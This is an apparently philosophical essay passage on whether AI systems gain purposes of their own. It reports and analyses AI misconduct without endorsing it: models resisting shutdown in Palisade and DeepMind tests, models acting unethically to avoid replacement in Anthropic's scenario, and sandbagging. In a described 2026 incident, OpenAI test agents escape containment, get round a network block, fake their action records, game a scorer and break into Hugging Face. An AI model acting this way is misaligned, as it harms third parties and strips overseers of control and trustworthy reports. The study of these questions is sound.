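In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models prevented the shutdown and went on with the problems, which might suggest that they wanted to survive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the behaviour less surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no indication that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

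Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions conflicted. They built a similar test for their company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each wording of the instructions 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so a run in which it first looked around counted as a failure even if it did nothing to prevent the shutdown. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when the instructions had not mentioned shutdown beforehand, and in 84% when they had warned that a shutdown might come and told it to comply.

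The researchers read the reasoning that Gemini had produced in the runs where it failed. It was often about how to finish the maths, and sometimes about whether the shutdown notice was itself part of the puzzle. They then rewrote the instructions to make clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, and that the way to comply was to go on asking for problems. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also did so when they told it that a newer model would replace it and that they would wipe it from the machine. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied with the same wordings in all 500 of their runs. (A perfect record over 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.)

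Palisade's follow-up tested thirteen models and varied the wording of the instructions. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time under the original instructions. When Palisade told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction".

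The two groups' results differ partly because they worded their instructions differently. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own test, those instructions worked less well than the ones DeepMind had written. Thorstad doubts that Palisade's results support any broad conclusion about danger. The results come from a single task in which no model could do significant harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

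#### Was it a misreading?

"Misreading" fits o3 and GPT-5 well, because a single added instruction nearly or completely ended their resistance. It fits Grok 4 less well, because a model that obeys only the third and most emphatic instruction has probably understood the first. Grok 4 may have understood that the user wanted it to allow the shutdown and still given more weight to finishing the maths. That would be a fourth explanation, in which the model has only the goals the user set but ranks them differently from how the user wanted. If so, the resistance did not come from an independent purpose, although the ranking may be unintended.

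The bias–variance test would not have distinguished these explanations. With two outcomes, Grok 4's incoherence would be 0.33 when it resisted 67% of the time and 0.98 when it resisted 2% of the time. A change of wording would have made the same model's failures look scattered instead of steady.

This also bears on whether new purposes require new powers. Nobody retrained Grok 4 between wordings, so its intrinsic powers stayed the same while the end it served in practice changed. The user had set these ends, so the case is not a counterexample to Roden, but it shows how easily a language model's behaviour can be redirected without changing what the model can do.

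A model's abilities probably do matter in another way, because preventing a shutdown takes some skill. The three models that resisted most under the original instructions were also the most capable. A weaker model that let the shutdown happen may have given it priority, or may have been unable to prevent it, so its compliance is poor evidence of what it would do if it were more capable.

#### Is any wish to survive left over?

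As with the taxi driver's petrol stop, one can check whether a model still tries to keep running when it has no task left to finish. The DeepMind researchers moved the shutdown request to after the model had handed in its answers, and all three of their models complied every time. In this setting, staying on seems to have been a means of finishing the maths rather than an end in itself.

Someone worried about AI could reply that this is the problem, since almost any task can give a system a reason to stay on, just as delivering parcels gave the robot a reason to charge its battery. Thorstad objects that a system may have several goals, and that survival can help with one without helping with all of them taken together, because the system may also care about doing what people ask. The clarified instructions seem to have worked this way, by giving the models a further goal that outweighed the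 maths. How reassuring this is depends on whether people can foresee the conflicts that need such an instruction, and a user who asks for help with his photographs is unlikely to add that the model should let him close his laptop.

Another experiment is harder to explain by a conflict between tasks. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where a manager planned to replace them, and many took unethical steps to stop him. In one variant, the experimenters gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same aims. Most models still acted against the manager. In their written reasoning, they sometimes appealed directly to self-preservation and sometimes doubted that the replacement's aims were the same. The experimenters could not say how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, from poor reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

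### Washoe, Nim and Clever Hans

Language models are trained on many stories in which a machine fights for its life, so a model may produce the expected ending when an experimenter sets up such a story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI **scheming**, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

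Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a phrase, but she may have been signing separately for the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, until he recorded and analysed the sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign sentence just repeated the few words for "give me an orange". The records better fitted the simpler explanation that Nim had learned he would get food if he kept signing.

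The trainers had repeated an old mistake. In the early twentieth century, crowds watched a horse called Clever Hans answer sums by stamping his hoof. His trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the study of scheming, including a reliance on striking anecdotes. In one well-known example, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep machines out. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website because the model could not.

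Some studies also lack a suitable comparison. In one study of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, the experimenters told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. One would expect the same result from a model that follows instructions.

A lack of theory makes the results harder to interpret. Summerfield and colleagues describe a test in which the experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two. They argue that many scheming experiments also set up two conflicting goals, but with a more menacing story. In the shutdown tests, the goals were to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown.

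A model that wavers between two desserts has no hidden purpose, and wavering between maths and shutdown is no better evidence of one. The comparison is less useful for judging danger, because a diner can order another dessert if the model recommends the wrong one, but a user who can't switch a system off has lost the usual way of correcting its mistakes.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which suggest that a model has beliefs and desires. They prefer to compare it with an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle at home, and the performance tells us little about what he wants. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one dramatic scene. But a model connected to real software can do damage while playing a role, and the user may not know which role the request has prompted. To find out whether a goal persists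 across roles, an experimenter would have to vary the story and see what stays the same.

Language models are much better subjects for this kind of experiment than the chimpanzee Nim was, because researchers can run many identical copies of a model and change one sentence in the prompt for half of them. The DeepMind researchers did almost exactly this, which provided the sort of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The DeepMind results support the simpler explanation in one setting. Summerfield and colleagues still think the risk of scheming in future models is serious enough to deserve better experiments, and they do not conclude that it is impossible or even unlikely.

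### What experts expect

Experts who worry about AI may disagree about which of these explanations to worry about. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi survey of 272 of them, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over three rounds, the experts anonymously rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030 and gave their reasons. Between rounds, they could read one another's reasons and change their minds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

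On average, the experts who rated AI misalignment gave it about a 17% chance of leading to catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions, and a 9% chance even if they took practical, affordable ones. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figures were higher, at 21.5% without new precautions and 12% with them. That category covers harm from what a system can do, whether the cause is a malicious user, a misaligned system or a failure. An expert could therefore give it a very high probability while thinking that AI systems have no goals except the ones people give them.

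The list also included the welfare of AI systems. When Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for addressing this risk, the experts disagreed over whether the harm in question was to AI systems or to people. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement of the risk's importance, and the researchers left the ratings out of their main charts. Whether an AI system has interests that someone could harm is a separate question from whether it has goals. A homing torpedo, for example, has a goal but gains nothing from reaching it.

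## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

Experimenters staged the shutdown tests and the fictional company to see what a model would do, but nobody staged the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents resisted their developer's limits. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when hundreds of agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

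### An impossible task and a message board

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to break in through that weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the weakness doesn't let anyone in. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of tasks have this problem, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's trials.

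OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model with its own tools. It intended them to work alone and without internet access, some for days. About 95% of the agents behind the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared service for installing software, and it asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

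The agents didn't need to attack anyone to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and an agent could have passed by handing it in. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI never ran, and some of them hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would show how it worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. By 13 July agents had run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied private data and code.

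### What the investigators know about motive

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records that included it. They picked 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model label every reason each one gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
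| Credentials or computers that all the agents could use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents took part in the attack mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly for solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues therefore think the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. OpenAI's report and early coverage by Fortune (2026) describe the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Agents with either motive were trying to pass, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of someone else's attempt might reveal both the solution and how the scorer judged it.

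These numbers are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, labelled the records, and the investigators had no time to check its labels in detail. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had faked, though every fake the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material from their report.

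A model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour. We have some reason to trust the agents' reasoning here, because they worked hard at falsifying the record of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. Their behaviour also sometimes fitted the reasons they gave. One agent, which had handed out hundreds of assignments, hoped that Hugging Face's network would lead to the programs the agents had to break into. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may simply have run out of time.

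Misreading the instructions explains little of what the agents did here, though it explained much of the resistance in the shutdown tests. One agent wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another agent refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. Objections like these rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

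### A fault in containment

OpenAI failed to contain its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the chances the company missed. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which the staff on duty traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run need not be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to exchange notes.

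The weak barriers explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried. If the barriers were the whole explanation, we would expect agents to get out by accident and a working barrier to stop them. But one agent tried to reach the internet, met a block and then found a way round it. Braithwaite and Nagel looked for this kind of persistence in goal-directed systems.

### An unwanted step towards a set goal

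If breaking out was only a means of passing the test, agents that could pass honestly would have had little reason to break out. OpenAI's figures support this. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. If that percentage counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks.

The agents were pursuing a passing score, which is a wrong version of the intended goal, like the pupil's aim of passing French exams. OpenAI wanted to measure whether a model could use a particular weakness, and when nobody can use it, the model should fail. The attack also resembles the parcel robot's charging of its battery, a step that follows from an imposed end, but it couldn't have been a step towards what OpenAI wanted, because stealing a pass could only spoil the measurement.

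Training probably encouraged this. In one case that OpenAI found, it had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Both cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common over the training runs that OpenAI examined. This case is closer to Wiener's war game than to CoinRun, because OpenAI had sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, while the CoinRun trainers had rewarded only what they wanted.

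OpenAI is the only source for this account of the training. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder, METR had asked AI companies in late July, shortly before that agreement, to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them, preferably with independent researchers.

OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments after the incident, that giving models the standard instructions and software its customers use could reduce their tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. The standard instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, so this result suggests that the break-in did not come from a fixed purpose that the agents would pursue whatever anyone told them. But the experiments changed the instructions and the software together, so we can't tell how much the instructions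 mattered.

### A purpose of the agents' own

The best evidence that the agents had a purpose of their own is how they treated one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might teach the others something about the scorer. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to run the experiment. Another agent agreed to end its run early after others pressed it, although it still had a very large computing-time budget.

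Many of these volunteers believed they could no longer pass their own tests, because they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to notice. They kept working for the others anyway, so helping was not just a means of passing.

The agents may have helped one another for less dramatic reasons, though. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they extended the habit to channels it had not approved. The agents may also have treated one another's messages as instructions. On either explanation, the helping would be a distorted form of something people trained the models to do. Whether it counts as an independent purpose is disputable, as it is for the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin. The agents were also still helping each other to pass OpenAI's test.

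An agent would show evidence of a more independent purpose if it kept attacking Hugging Face after learning that the flag alone was enough, or if it used stolen access for something unrelated to any task. The investigators had little chance to see what the agents would do after passing, because the test shuts an agent down once it submits an answer. They could not test this afterwards either, because OpenAI had locked the research model away.

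Some agents did have looser aims. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. One agent gave intellectual value as a reason for helping another with its task. But exploring is useful for almost any goal, including getting a passing score, so we can't infer much from it about which goal an agent has.

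### Abilities and access

The break-in depended on both the model's ability and its access. The agents could find unknown flaws in software and combine them. They also had access to a shared service that reached beyond their own machines, and later had stolen credentials. They used their skill to turn a little access into a lot more. A less capable model with the same connection would probably have got nowhere, and the same model could not have reached Hugging Face from a computer with no connections.

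Access explains the timing better. On the morning of 11 July, an agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI retrained the models that morning, so their intrinsic powers presumably stayed the same, but their relational powers grew as each discovery became available to the whole group. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done, even with far more time.

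Neither ability nor access explains why the agents attacked a scorer. A security consultant with the same skills and credentials could have reported the hole. The agents were already trying to get a passing score before they had the message board or the credentials, and they went looking for both to help them pass. During the incident, then, the purpose came first and led them to the new powers. Training may have strengthened their skill and their habit of cheating at the same time, as it did with the CoinRun agent's jumping and its running to the right.

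### Could they have carried on without OpenAI?

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, though they suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

By then the agents had stored tools and stolen data on outside machines and left programs there that could carry out commands but could not decide what to do next. To keep going, an agent would have needed a copy of the model's weights and enough hardware to run it somewhere else. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers the whole time, so the incident was not a disconnection in Roden's sense.

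Some of the earlier agents' work outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to take control of the service again. This is a little like inheritance, but OpenAI still had to start the new agents and supply the computers.

OpenAI supplied the power for the whole attack without knowing that the attack was happening, so this dependence did not give it control at the time either. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI could then shut down the models and lock away their weights, which it had largely done by 25 July.

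### What failed between OpenAI and its agents

Safety engineers can analyse such failures by starting with the controls rather than with motives. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that industries such as aviation use to find hazards. A *controller*, here a person or organisation, has to keep a *controlled process* within safe limits. It acts on the process through an *actuator*, such as an off switch, and learns about it through a *sensor*, such as an alarm. It also relies on a *process model*, its own picture of how the process works. Control can fail at any of these points, even when every component works as its designers intended.

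The paper appeared seven months before the incident, but its categories are easy to apply:

| Where control can fail | What happened in 2026 | Does the explanation need the AI to have goals? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's rules for acting | Staff left the test running after the alarm on 27 June | No |
| The controller's process model | OpenAI underestimated what agents could do with the shared service | No, but mistaking an AI's goals would also be a failure of this kind |
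| The sensor | OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended | No, unless the AI falsifies the reports for a reason |
| The actuator | No clear example, since the agents stopped when OpenAI shut down their runs | Only if the AI blocks the command for a reason |
| The controlled process | Agents sought a passing score by forbidden means | Usually |

The last row includes the word "usually" because Barrett and colleagues describe most failures inside the AI in terms of its goals. The AI may pursue only some of the intended goals, rank them differently or have others of its own. But they also count it as a failure of control when an AI understands its controller's aims better than the controller does and refuses a command that would cause harm, even though that AI has the right goal.

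One could rewrite these entries without mentioning goals. "The agents did not stay within the permitted network" is enough to record the failure and to justify a stronger barrier. Engineers can design that barrier without assuming that the agents wanted to get out.

Knowing the agents' goals helps an engineer predict where the next failure will be. Unlike water, which presses on every weak point whatever lies behind it, the agents chose Hugging Face because they expected to find something there about the scorer. An engineer who knew this could have predicted that they would be interested in other places with records of the test. The engineer could also have seen that telling the agents how the scorer really worked might remove their reason to look, a remedy that a list of weak barriers would not have suggested.

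Barrett and colleagues leave interactions between AI agents inside the controlled process out of their classification. In July these interactions turned one agent's request for help into an attack by hundreds. An engineer could treat the 1,200 agents as a single process, but would then miss the assignments, vetoes and appeals to sacrifice through which they directed one another. In doing so, the agents acted as one another's controllers, which OpenAI had never meant them to be.

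## Economies and institutions that stop serving people

An economy could stop serving people even if nobody and nothing in it had that aim. Charles Stross imagines an extreme case in his novel *Accelerando*, which Roden discusses. Software agents trade with one another in a system called Economics 2.0, which matches supply with demand too fast for anyone with a human kind of consciousness to keep up. Even technologically enhanced people become redundant. The system eventually turns inhabited planets into raw material for more "productive" uses.

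Each of these traders presumably has some aim, since it makes bids and requests. But the trading could get rid of people even if no trader wants them gone, as long as planets are a cheap source of material and their inhabitants can't outbid the software. Roden points out that Stross, as the author, can decide that this future is dreadful, whereas we might find a real one harder to judge. It is also hard to say whose purpose the trading would serve.

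### Means that become ends

Suppose a clinic buys booking software that allows only ten-minute appointments. The doctors complain at first, because some patients need longer. A few years later the managers boast that no appointment takes more than ten minutes, and they hire doctors who work quickly.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner called this kind of change **reverse adaptation**. According to Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from the book, people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have, where they would usually choose means to suit their ends. The sociologist Robert Merton had similarly noticed that know-how can become valuable for its own sake.

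The booking software has no goal. The new purpose belongs to the managers, but they didn't choose it on its merits, and a new manager who kept the software would probably end up with the same purpose. Winner therefore thought we should ask *what* governs a technological society as well as who does. *Reframing Technocracy* quotes a passage in which he wonders whether certain requirements prevail no matter who officially holds power.

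The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a broader claim about "technique", by which he meant efficient methods of every kind, from machines to ways of running an office. *Ellul and Technique* lists **self-augmentation** among the features he ascribed to technical progress. Technique grows by itself, in the sense that each advance makes others possible and creates problems that call for more technique. For example, cars cause traffic jams, so engineers install traffic lights and then need software to time them. Nobody has to plan the overall growth, even though people do all the inventing.

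Roden thinks that technology as a whole follows no end, and denies that it is even a monster "ruled by impersonal principles of efficiency". Ellul may have held a similar view, since his book *The Technological System* has a chapter called "Causal Progression and Absence of Finality", which suggests that technique develops out of what already exists rather than towards a goal.

Roden's view is plausible because efficiency depends on the goal. A jet is efficient if the goal is to cross an ocean quickly, but not if the goal is to save fuel. Anyone who claims that technology tends toward efficiency therefore has to say what it is efficient at, and it is hard to think of an answer that covers both bombs and bandages. But even if technology as a whole has no direction, some part of it, such as an industry or a government, might have one.

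### How a state could stop needing its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how institutions could stop serving people even if no machine seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. They think the second influence is easy to underestimate because it has always been present.

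They describe how it might weaken in a state:

1. **The state needs its citizens.** It needs their taxes, and it needs people to serve as soldiers and officials. It also needs most people to obey the law without force. A government that relies on a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools, and Kulveit and colleagues think this sort of investment helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.
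2. **AI becomes an attractive substitute.** Governments adopt it because rival states are doing so and because it may cost less than human officials. If they can control it, it also won't take bribes or build up a power base.
3. **Taxes come from elsewhere.** Once AI systems produce most of the country's output, the government can live on taxes from AI profits. It then has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive.
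4. **Orders no longer need people to carry them out.** Human soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats them or their families risks a coup. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and better surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it starts.
5. **The law becomes hard to follow.** If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need an AI system to tell them what the law is. Politicians may have to rely on similar systems for advice.

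Elections could continue throughout, and public services might even improve. People could live well while having less and less influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people could no longer secure basic freedoms or even food. None of the steps requires an AI system to have a goal of its own, and every system might do exactly what its operators asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it.

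The evidence for the third step comes from *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their citizens pay little tax and tend to take less part in politics, while the government can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that a state can depend less on its citizens' taxes and still answer to them. Norway still needs people as soldiers and officials, though, and no existing country shows what happens when a state can do without people altogether.

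Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income would only shift the problem to the state. People would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. They would have to trust the state more just when they had less influence over it.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would slide into this without serious conflict. He objects that such scenarios extend present trends, assume present attitudes will persist, and include only feedback that makes matters worse.

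He argues that in reality people also respond to what they think is coming. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Likewise, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before anyone has built it. He calls this a "social singularity". He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, since people still have to decide whether to go through it.

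Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and stop it. They answer that those who hold back lose out to those who don't. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours. They also mention resistance through strikes, boycotts and protests, but they mostly explain how AI would weaken it.

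Jedlička's objection shows that the outcome is less likely than the scenario makes it seem, but doesn't rule it out. A strike works only while employers need workers, so workers who expect to lose this leverage have a reason to use it early. Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable either. They suggest measures such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of important decisions, though they expect companies to look for ways round them.

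### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), describes pressures like competition more generally as **robust agent-agnostic processes**, which tend to play out the same way whichever agents carry out their steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but it doesn't much matter who they are. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert her alone.

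Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until their network can run without anyone outside it. For a while they sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. Later the companies no longer need people's cooperation, and their factories use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

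In a second version of the story, software replaces the engineers before it replaces the managers. In a third, the banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose influence. All three end the same way. Critch compares competition to a control loop, because faster methods of production replace slower ones no matter who introduces them. He concludes that fixing or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough, and that people may also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

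#### Is the fault in the machines after all?

Several commenters on the post thought its machines must have the wrong goals, because software that really served a company's owners would hardly keep building factories until the owners suffocated, and would at least warn the board.

Critch replied that the board might have told the software to stop consulting it, because consultation is slow and rival companies have given it up. Every board might wish the others would slow down, yet they might still fail to agree to do so. One critic answered that software which keeps a board happy from day to day while leading it towards disaster is not serving the board, so the fault is still in the software. Another thought that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell them when one was needed.

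They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Suppose that most companies reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on people. If a company's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, this one will have grown by a factor of

**10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900**

It would have grown enormously, but would be about 31% smaller relative to the others than when it started. The critic who suggested these figures put the loss at about half, but the decline is slow either way. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He was more worried about the early stages, when a company or country that neglected people might gain a quick lead and others might copy it.

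The critics are probably right that Critch's ending also requires something to go badly wrong in the individual systems. But a group can produce a result that none of its members wants. Fishing fleets have depleted fish stocks that every crew depended on, because a crew that held back would only have left more fish for the others.

### Dependence and response

These accounts suggest asking whether any system that is supposed to serve people still depends on them, and whether it still responds to what they want. We can call these two questions together the **dependence criterion**.

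We can test for dependence by asking what would happen if everyone went on strike, and for response by asking what would happen if people's wants changed. For example, if all coffee drinkers switched to tea, coffee growers would lose money and some would plant something else.

| System | Would it stop if people withdrew their work? | Would it change if their wants changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee trade | Yes | Yes |
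| A forced-labour camp | Yes | Not if only the prisoners' wants changed |
| An automatic sprinkler that follows a gardener's settings | Not for some time | Yes |
| The production web at the end of Critch's story | No | No |

A prison camp depends on its prisoners but doesn't serve them. A sprinkler serves a gardener even though it doesn't need her work from day to day. Both cases are consistent with the claim made by Kulveit and colleagues, which is only that a system's dependence on people *tends* to keep it responsive to them by giving them some leverage over it. Even prisoners have some leverage, because they can sometimes slow down their work.

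We can apply these tests without a theory of agency, since a strike would stop a port whether or not the port is an agent. But we still have to decide whose wants matter, because a company may respond promptly to its shareholders and hardly at all to the people who live next to its factory. For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that we often lack an outside standard for judging how well a society serves people.

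Reverse adaptation also makes the test of response less reliable. If the clinic's patients come to prefer ten-minute appointments because they have never known anything else, the clinic will pass. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want, but think we can still compare how well people fare. At the clinic, this would mean checking whether patients get better as well as whether they are satisfied.

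### Has the system gained a purpose?

A system that fails both tests no longer serves people, but like the island plant after the epidemic, it has not necessarily begun to pursue anything else. A government that ignores most of its citizens may serve a few of them very well, in which case its purpose is still human.

We can use the older tests of persistence and plasticity to find out whether a system has a purpose of its own. The production web does quite well on them, because it reaches higher output by several routes and the business moves to another country when one imposes strict rules. But city traffic can do well on them too. When a council widens a busy road, more people may drive until the jams return. This resembles Nagel's pattern, in which one change makes up for another, but attributing a goal to the traffic itself adds nothing because the drivers' goals already explain the jams.

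Much the same seems true of the production web, except that competition also removes the slower companies. This can make the whole web look determined, as a line of Ray's parasites did. Critch prefers not to call such processes agents, because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For anyone who wants to, he offers a rough definition in which the larger agent's boundary cuts across those of the agents it runs on, and the larger agent tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them. A market could then be an agent that includes the sales department of one company and the purchasing department of another.

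Even if we accept that definition and call higher output the web's goal, that goal is probably not independent of people. The owners asked each company to produce more, though nobody asked for the harm to the air. The result looks like a wrong version of something people wanted, as with the CoinRun agent's running to the right. The web is also a weaker case than CoinRun, because the game agent is clearly one system and the web may not be.

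### Should disconnection exclude economies?

Roden limits disconnection to agents in order to exclude hulks and discarded phones. That reason does not apply to the production web, which keeps itself running and builds more factories without help. The web would also satisfy the definition in his earlier chapter, since technical change has taken it out of the Wide Human. It might even be an agent by the undemanding standard of *Posthuman Life*, because it maintains itself by using its surroundings. Wennemann would presumably exclude it, since nothing in the story shows that the web as a whole can respond to reasons. Excluding such an economy is therefore justified only if there is a good reason to prefer a stricter theory of agency.

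It is easier to justify excluding a state that has stopped responding to its citizens but still needs some of them to run its power stations. Whether or not that state is an agent, it has not left the Wide Human, though its citizens may have lost as much as they would have to a runaway machine.

New abilities matter in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, though not in the way Roden's powers claim would suggest. A government can't replace its soldiers and officials with machines until the machines can do their jobs. The new abilities therefore make the government less dependent on its citizens, but they don't give any machine a new purpose. A government can also become less dependent on its citizens without better machines. One that discovers a large oil field may need its taxpayers less, even if its drills are no better than its neighbours'.

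## An agent that nobody could recognise

Whether an economy could disconnect depends partly on whether it is an agent, and Roden came to doubt that any theory could settle in general whether something is an agent. He argued in 2018 that only agents can disconnect, so recognising a disconnection requires knowing whether the thing that left is an agent. But he held that no theory of agency applies to every possible agent, and therefore that there is no general criterion for disconnection.

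The claim about theories of agency needs the most defence, since philosophers have proposed many theories and one of them might be right. Roden argues against the usual reasons for thinking all agents must resemble us, and describes an agent that might not fit any theory we have.

### Bounded and unbounded views

A **bounded** view of agency holds that every agent must meet certain conditions, which we can discover by reflecting on our own case. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets it out as an argument:

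1. All agents satisfy certain conditions on thought and action.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these conditions apply to all agents.
3. Human beings know that they are agents.
4. So human beings can infer that all agents satisfy the conditions.
5. Posthumans would be agents.
6. So human beings can infer that posthumans would satisfy the conditions too.

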